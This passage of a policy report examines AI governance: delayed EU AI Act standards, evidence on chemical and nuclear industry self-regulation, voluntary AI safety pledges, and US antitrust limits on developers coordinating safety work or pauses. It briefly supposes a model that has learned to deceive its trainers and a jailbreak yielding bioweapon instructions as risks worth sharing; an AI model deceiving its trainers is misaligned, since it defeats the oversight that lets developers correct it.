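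Standards bodies should be good at the compatibility standards that AI developers need, such as a common format for threat reports or a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. They can also write rules about how much testing is enough, but someone else may have to enforce them.

### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union has tried to give legal force to standards written by committees. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company may ignore these standards and prove compliance another way. But if it follows a standard that the European Commission has formally accepted, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a strong reason to care what the standards contain.

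In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Both organisations are made up of the national standards bodies of European countries, which send experts to a joint committee called JTC 21. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025.

The committee missed its deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so only on 30 October 2025. That month the two organisations adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, about twenty months late. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that won enough support in the consultation could skip the final vote. These measures save time by giving most participants fewer chances to object, a trade-off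 one would expect from the research on committees.

The law's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the delay meant companies would have had to comply before they knew what the standards required. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a group of high-risk systems that includes hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

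The subject was new and the request was large, so the committee might have been late even if everyone had wanted to finish. But linking the law's timetable to the committee's progress changes the members' incentives. In Farrell and Saloner's model, both firms lose from delay, so one eventually gives way. If a late standard also postpones an expensive legal duty, a company may gain from every extra month of discussion. The AI Act lets the Commission break such a deadlock by writing common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and following those gives companies the same legal benefit as following the standards.

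## Does industry self-regulation change what firms do?

Standards bodies usually leave companies to decide whether to follow their safety rules. Under industry self-regulation, competitors agree on rules that go further than the law and take some responsibility for making sure everyone follows them. Researchers have studied two American examples closely. The chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. Both industries wanted to repair a reputation that all their companies shared, but they enforced their rules very differently.

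### A code without penalties

King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Apart from people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association therefore made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

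The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not require any particular result. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but a company could meet that requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for neglecting the code.

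To find out whether the code reduced pollution, King and Lenox used a federal database to which manufacturing plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions every year. They studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these firms belonged to Responsible Care, and they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how large an accidental spill must be before the law requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. A firm's score was the average of these differences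 across its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

By this measure, members were dirtier than non-members when the code began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox also found that, after 1990, the yearly rate of reduction in firms' total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half during the study, so anyone looking only at members might have thought the code was a success.

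The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that the code brought no benefit. When King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier.

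*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found a larger and clearer harm than the earlier study. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Since the average plant was cutting pollution by 4 percent a year, the increase offset between three and four years of progress.

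The same two economists found that the code prevented accidents. The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) is that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have avoided losses of $180 million a year.

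The difference between accidents and pollution may come from who suffers the harm. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own staff, so the company gains by adopting a safer procedure it learns from another member. Emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If AI pledges work the same way, they will do more to prevent failures that interrupt a developer's business than to stop criminals from using its models against strangers.

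### Who joins, and what the auditors check

A code without penalties may appeal most to the companies that most need it, even though they are the least likely to follow it. Suppose membership is worth $5 million a year to a dirty firm, which can cite it in court, and $2 million to a clean one. Following the code would cost the dirty firm $8 million and the clean one $1 million, because the clean firm already does most of what it requires. If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins, ignores the code and gains $5 million. If the association reliably expels firms that break the rules, the dirty firm stays out, because joining and complying would lose it $3 million. The clean firm gains $1 million by joining and complying in either case, at least until outsiders notice that dirty firms are members too and membership loses its value.

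Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises a study with Jennifer Nash that compared four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract more polluting firms, while another attracted cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that didn't comply. Four programmes are too few to establish that expulsion explains the difference, and Lenox presents this explanation as speculation.

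One association of chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, did expel members. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that it ended three memberships in 1995 because the companies refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and later ended nine more because companies refused an on-site inspection. Distributors accepted these rules because their suppliers demanded it. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, so a distributor might face a different audit from every supplier, and a single common audit was less work. A manufacturer could also stop doing business with a distributor that failed an audit.

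Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners. Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI developers, could in principle refuse to supply any developer that would not accept an independent audit. But it would lose sales, and the developer might buy from someone else or sue.

Outside audits do not always change what companies do. From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to be certified by an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

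The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Nash explains that in the programme's earlier, optional audits, a verification team confirmed that a company had a written plan for responding to a transport accident but did not judge whether the plan was effective. A company could pass such an audit by keeping good files, without changing its emissions. Some manufacturers paid for more detailed reviews of their distributors, which described how workers unloaded the trucks. An AI auditor can likewise either read a developer's testing policy or rerun the tests.

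### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has far fewer members than Responsible Care. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, counted 27 in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. These members had given INPO authority to demand changes from any of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one company's plant could ruin them all.

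The pressure begins with an inspection roughly every two years, when INPO staff and experienced engineers from other utilities spend about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work as well as read their procedures. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that Ho Nieh, the head of the NRC, says this process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. The team writes a critical report, and INPO gives the plant an unpublished rating.

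INPO shows its ratings to the chief executives of the other utilities. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face people who understand the problem and may suffer from it. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. Confidentiality also helps, because a plant's staff can admit mistakes to inspectors without the press reporting them.

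A bad inspection can also raise insurance premiums, since the industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's findings to set them. Trout nevertheless thinks INPO relies mostly on peer pressure.

If all this fails, INPO can turn to the regulator. King and Lenox say INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His best-known example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that management's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom only once the plant was closed and losing money.

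### How much of the credit belongs to INPO

Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but nobody can test this by comparing members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, because every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, both of which may also have reduced the risk. Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit for the industry's improvement and lists several other organisations that helped (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

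The United States has not had another serious reactor accident since INPO began, but this is only weak evidence that INPO reduced the risk. About 100 reactors have operated there for some 45 years since then, which makes about 4,500 reactor-years. If the chance of a serious accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in the whole period would be 64 percent. If INPO had halved the risk, the figure would be 80 percent, so an accident-free record was likely either way.

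The industry has also had near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught the problem in the years it took to develop.

The best reason to think INPO changes what firms do is that people can trace how, at particular plants, an inspector's finding embarrasses the chief executive and leads to a repair. INPO therefore very likely has some effect, but these cases don't show how large it is. E&E News reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join, which may now be creating a comparison group, but their reactors will be too different from the old ones for a clean test.

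### Fishing villages and AI companies

Differences between the two industries probably explain much of the contrast in how self-regulation affected them. The last column of the table covers the same questions for frontier AI developers.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's failure hurt the rest? | Yes | Yes, severely | Yes, but some also compete on their reputation for safety |
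| Number of firms | 130 to 160 | 27 | About six American leaders, plus Chinese rivals and newcomers |
| Who checks conduct? | The firm itself | Engineers from INPO and other utilities | Mostly the firm, with some outside testers |
| What happens to a violator? | An offer of help | Shame before peers, higher premiums, a call to the regulator | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
| Do the firms compete? | Yes | Very little when INPO began | Intensely |

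The last row may matter as much as the others. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by the state. A utility could explain a safety improvement to another without losing customers, and could usually recover the cost of its own through its prices. An AI developer that spends six months on a safeguard may lose customers to a rival that did not.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics with Williamson, studied a similar problem in fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she asked how some communities had shared such resources for centuries without exhausting them, and found eight features that the lasting arrangements had in common:

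- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for most users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and rise for repeated or serious violations
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- a government that respects the users' right to organise
- smaller groups within larger ones, where the resource is large

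Ostrom's list includes monitoring and penalties, which also mattered in the industrial cases. It doesn't require a small group, and some of the Spanish irrigation systems in the book had thousands of farmers. Such large groups could manage because monitoring took almost no effort. A farmer waiting for a turn at the water had good reason to watch the one whose turn was ending. Rival AI developers can't watch each other's training runs, so even six companies may find it harder to police one another than thousands of farmers did.

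The list also doesn't mention reputation. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting their public image, a less direct interest, and that a trade association can improve that image without reducing pollution. AI developers are somewhere between the two. A catastrophe would hurt them too, which gives them a reason to want real precautions, but for lesser failures a good publicity campaign may be cheaper than a safeguard.

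AI developers would find it difficult to set clear limits on membership. A fishing village can keep out a stranger's boat, but any company with enough money and chips can train a powerful model, possibly in a country where the other developers have no influence. Developers also lack graduated penalties, with no accepted step between a private complaint and a public quarrel. Ostrom's communities often began with a small fine, and Lenox notes that lobstermen in some New England harbours cut the buoys from the traps of people who overfish. AI developers could create graduated penalties by agreeing that an evaluator will first warn a company privately, then tell the other chief executives, and publish its finding only if the company still does nothing.

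Developers do better on the right to organise, because the US government has encouraged them to regulate themselves, though antitrust law limits what they may agree to. They also have places to revise their rules, including the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that such forums help programmes succeed. But King put two other conditions first: impartial evaluation, and pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation.

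### What companies did with their earlier promises

AI developers made their first large set of joint promises in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House. The group later grew to 16. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, letting outsiders report flaws, and protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The White House did not create a body to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

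Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues did some of that checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

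A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company may have had good security without disclosing it, which is sometimes sensible. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because a company that scored well may have already been doing the same things before it signed. King and Lenox could check for this because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, starting before the code existed. Nobody has a comparable record of AI developers' safety work before and after 2023.

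The Seoul promises of May 2024 were more specific. Each company promised to define in a safety framework the level at which risks became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris the following February. Four more companies later joined the original 16. By March 2025, METR listed 12 that had published a framework.

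Some of those 12 companies kept the promise late or loosely. Elon Musk's xAI released only a draft in time for the summit, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it in August. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its word by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before publishing safety information about it. Late that year, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and none scored above 35 percent.

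These pledges had some effect. Several companies that had never published a safety framework produced one within months of a public deadline. Outsiders could easily see which companies had published one, and those without one stood out. It is much harder to judge in advance whether a company would withhold a profitable model, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

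### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published a new set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The document's title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes its four layers of protection:

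- controls on frontier models
- internal monitoring
- independent audits
- oversight by the company's board

Three of these layers are inside the company and resemble Responsible Care's management practices, which a firm could adopt without changing its results. Independent audits could add more, but the failure of chemical certification suggests that their value will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine and whom they are allowed to tell. INPO's inspectors report to an institute that can embarrass a chief executive in front of the whole industry. The parties to the accord announced no penalty for a company that fails or refuses an audit, and the accord is "morally binding," which means that nobody can enforce it in court.

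Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving the commitments legal force, which may answer some of those questions.

The prospect of a law can make companies behave better, but it may give the industry as a whole a stronger reason to comply than it gives any single company. Suppose keeping the commitments costs each of six companies $40 million a year, and a new law would cost each of them $200 million a year. The chance of a law is 10 percent if all six comply and rises by 10 percentage points for each one that doesn't. Breaking the commitments saves a company $40 million and adds only $20 million to its expected cost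 from the law, so it will break them. If all six do this, the chance of a law reaches 70 percent and each faces an expected cost of $140 million, compared with $60 million if all had complied.

The nuclear industry avoided this problem because the NRC could act against a single plant, so the owner of a bad plant risked losing its own licence. If the White House wants companies to take the accord seriously, threatening to exclude individual violators from government contracts would probably do more than a general warning that regulation may follow.

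Within ten weeks of the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed two more pledges. The first was French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked means of enforcement. The second was the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the other signatories to the ten principles.

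The more specific a promise is, the easier it is to catch a company breaking it. The Dumfries House signatories committed to a "human-centred approach", which almost any company could claim to have. A promise to maintain a working shutdown mechanism is easier to test, because an auditor could ask a developer without warning to switch off a running model, time how long it takes, and send the result to every other company that signed.

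## How much safety cooperation does antitrust law allow?

Antitrust law limits what competitors may promise one another, even when they mean well. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts have long read the rule as banning only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies it to AI developers. A judge has to decide whether the companies made an agreement, whether that kind of agreement is always illegal and, if it isn't, whether it harms competition more than it helps.

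### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that acts alone. If Anthropic delays a model and Google then decides for its own reasons to delay one too, neither has broken the law, even if each guessed what the other would do. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because parallel behaviour alone didn't suggest that they had agreed to it. But an understanding counts as an agreement even without a signature or meeting, and a court can infer one from what the companies said and did.

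OpenAI's charter comes close to what antitrust law prohibits. In it, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is about to build AGI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but would presumably need the other developer's consent to assist it. The two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI gives up a product.

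One company can lawfully commit to slowing down, as in the University of Chicago model, as long as its competitors really decide for themselves whether to follow.

### Agreements that are always illegal

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, meaning that they condemn the agreements without examining their effects. The usual examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output. Good intentions are no defence, so it is illegal for two developers to agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even to fund safety research. It is also illegal for them to agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, even to avoid duplicating work.

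A pact to delay new models closely resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually condemn automatically. They make exceptions when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when a product could not exist without some cooperation. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court examined a college sports association's limits on televised football games before striking them down, because universities have to agree on rules before they can play each other. AI developers could argue that courts have no experience with safety pauses. They would find it harder to argue that their product depends on a pause, because they already sell it without one.

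### How courts weigh the rest

Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", usually in three steps. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition, such as higher prices or fewer new products. The companies then have to show that their agreement also benefits competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

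Suppose three developers adopt a common test of hacking ability and send one another their results before each release. A customer sues and shows that the results revealed launch dates, and that all three companies relaxed once they knew nobody was about to overtake them. The developers answer that the test lets customers compare the models. The customer replies that the developers could have helped buyers just as much by publishing the results on launch day. The developers would probably lose at that step, and they could have avoided the problem by sending their results to a neutral body that kept the dates confidential.

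### The engineers who would not discuss fees

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) limits which benefits the companies can claim. The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, hurried work that would endanger the public.

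The Supreme Court rejected this defence without ruling on whether it was true. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad in its own case. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would practically repeal the Act.

Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing makes them careless would be making the engineers' argument. Common tests would be easier to defend, because they help buyers tell safe models from unsafe ones and choose the better product, as they should in a competitive market. Developers could similarly argue that a slowdown would lead people to buy more AI because they would trust it more, but they would have to persuade a judge that customers gain from getting better models later.

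### The five tasks in order of legal risk

Felstead thinks joint testing and exchanging incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that coordinated pauses are the hard case. Felstead does not rank the five tasks, but the analysis supports roughly this order.

| Task | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat and vulnerability information | Very low | Including launch dates, prices or customer data |
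| Agreeing on common tests | Low | Choosing a test to shut out a rival, or promising not to sell models that fail |
| Verifying compliance | Low to moderate | Letting rivals' staff see unreleased models |
| Responding jointly to an incident | Moderate | Withdrawing products together, or refusing a customer after the emergency is over |
| Limiting the pace of development or release | High | Making promises directly to one another |

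Verification carries less antitrust risk when it is done by an evaluator such as METR, which sells no models and can keep one developer's plans from another. Joint response is riskier than verification because the companies may decide together to cut off a customer, who could call it a boycott.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help one another deal with them. The Act is temporary, so the exemption lasts only if Congress keeps renewing it. The exemption would cover a warning about hackers trying to steal a developer's model. It probably would not cover a warning about a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, or about a model that has learned to deceive its trainers, although other developers may need those warnings just as urgently.

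### Four ways to pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and on similar models. The other developers hear about the failure and stop similar work too, until somebody has investigated and suitable precautions are in place. Felstead considers the legal risk of four versions:

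- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause. A court may well treat it as a restriction of output and condemn it *per se*.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if its own model or anyone else's fails. The rivals have promised each other nothing directly, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work. An independent auditor using fixed tests would give them some argument for the rule of reason.
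- The law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The first and last versions are legally safe because the rivals don't agree on anything. The two in between are hybrids, and antitrust law makes them harder to use, which pushes decisions about pace towards separate companies or the state. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a developer that broke an illegal contract to pause would owe its rivals nothing.

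### The request for a waiver

Dario Amodei recognised the problem in his essay of 12 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him as saying that the US government should mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

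Amodei and Altman could both be right, because they were talking about different tasks. Amodei wanted rivals to be able to discuss a slower pace, which is the riskiest task in the table. Altman was talking about giving people confidence in the companies' safety, and the companies can do much of that through tests and audits that the law probably already allows.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, told people to be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies wanted barriers against new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies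 had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, considerably more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Ferguson's suspicion makes sense for a slowdown or for rules that the largest companies write themselves. It is less persuasive as an argument against exempting threat reports, because a start-up loses nothing when Google warns OpenAI about a hacker, as long as the start-up can get the warning too.

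According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, some senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. It had not become law by mid-September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. By early December there was still no public sign of a waiver from the agencies or an exemption from Congress.

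### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes a subscription worth less.

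*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They cite a statement by OpenAI's Chris Lehane about working with Anthropic and Google as confirmation. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows they intended to go ahead anyway.

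The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together, even for a law that would restrict competition between them. Four chief executives can therefore ask Congress to impose a slowdown that they could not lawfully agree to themselves.

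Proving an agreement will be harder. The executives' public replies did not commit anyone to a particular delay, so a judge may decide that they were only opinions. The private talks might provide more evidence, but companies can discuss a standards body without agreeing to slow down. The subscribers would also have to show how much better their service would have been with models that nobody built. Nobody appears to have reported a ruling by early December.

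Even a weak case can change what executives are willing to say. Lawyers who have read the complaint in *Buist* will probably advise chief executives not to sign anything like the employees' July letter. Developers would then lose one way of learning that their rivals are worried too.

### Routes around the risk

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. The routes in the table offer different amounts of protection.

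| Route | Who has to act | Could it cover a slowdown? | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidance | FTC and Justice Department | Unlikely | None |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Only if the department accepts the plan | None |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president | Possibly | A legal defence |
| Law on research ventures and standards bodies | The organisers, by filing a notice | No | Smaller damages |
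| New exemption | Congress | If Congress says so | Full, within its terms |

The last column matters because private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases, and a promise from the government not to sue doesn't bind them.

Guidance would be the easiest to provide. From 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department had guidelines that described some collaborations as presumptively lawful. One "safety zone" covered partners with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research that competed with at least three independent research efforts. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and neither zone would have been much use to the leading AI developers, which are few and large. New guidance could instead list particular safety practices, as the agencies did for cybersecurity in 2014. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*,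 notes that Ferguson voted against withdrawing the guidelines. Ferguson may therefore be open to guidance even though he distrusts the request for an exemption.

A company can also send the Justice Department a specific plan and ask for a business review letter. The department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions. As of November 2025, no frontier developer seemed to have requested one, and Felstead suggests that they may fear the department would decline to say. Delay is another concern for companies that release models every few months, but the agencies can work quickly. During the 2020 pandemic, they aimed to answer urgent public health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

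Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can arrange voluntary agreements between companies to help with national defence. The companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out the agreements. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Such an agreement might cover a joint response to a major cyberattack, and perhaps a pause, but only if the president is willing to arrange it.

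### What a notice is worth

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government of their venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, rather than the usual three times that amount.

Suppose a joint testing laboratory would be worth $5 million to a developer. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that 20 million subscribers will prove that the laboratory's members delayed their models, costing each subscriber $2 a month for six months. The court would triple the total loss of $240 million to $720 million, and antitrust plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from one defendant. The developer's expected cost is then $7.2 million, so it stays out. With a notice on file, the damages would not be tripled, so the expected cost falls to $2.4 million and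 the developer joins.

The Act covers testing and the exchange of research information, but it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. It therefore does not protect an agreement to pause releases. Felstead proposes an amendment to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

Standards bodies get similar protection, but only if they follow open and balanced procedures and allow appeals. The protection covers the body, not the companies that take part. To qualify, SAFA would have to give a say to more than its three founders, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be liable for any side agreements.

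### Exemption or guidance

Felstead also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. The bill would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The FTC and the Justice Department could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The case for the bill is that developers need to warn each other quickly, and that only Congress can remove the threat of private lawsuits.

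Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagree. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities should get special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. They doubted that Congress would write a sensible rule, and one pointed out that agencies can amend guidance more easily when the technology changes. Another, who opposed any exemption, preferred that the government regulate AI developers directly.

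One expert also recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In the early 1980s, for example, steel companies recruited people to join the association that writes America's model electrical code. The recruits voted against a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The steel companies said plastic was a fire hazard, but they were also keeping out a cheaper rival. A group of AI developers with closed models could likewise use safety standards to keep out open models.

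The experts' advice works for the four less risky tasks, where companies mainly need reassurance, but not for a slowdown. One expert thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from accepting safety benefits as an excuse for harm to competition. If that is right, guidance can't make a pausing contract legal, and somebody else would bring the case even if the Justice Department wrote a favourable letter. The companies would need an exemption, an agreement under the Defense Production Act, or a law that orders them to pause.

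### Europe

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but its treaty contains a general exception. An agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as it restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings on buyers' electricity bills.

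The European Commission might therefore be more willing than an American court to accept an AI safety agreement. But AI developers would be delaying their best products, whereas the washing machine makers gave up a few inferior ones. The EU's standing exemption for joint research also does not cover most limits on output. An American waiver would not bind the Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, so developers that sell in both markets would need to satisfy both authorities. Developers can avoid the antitrust question where European law already requires a precaution, because they then need no agreement with rivals. The AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks.

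### A barrier or an excuse

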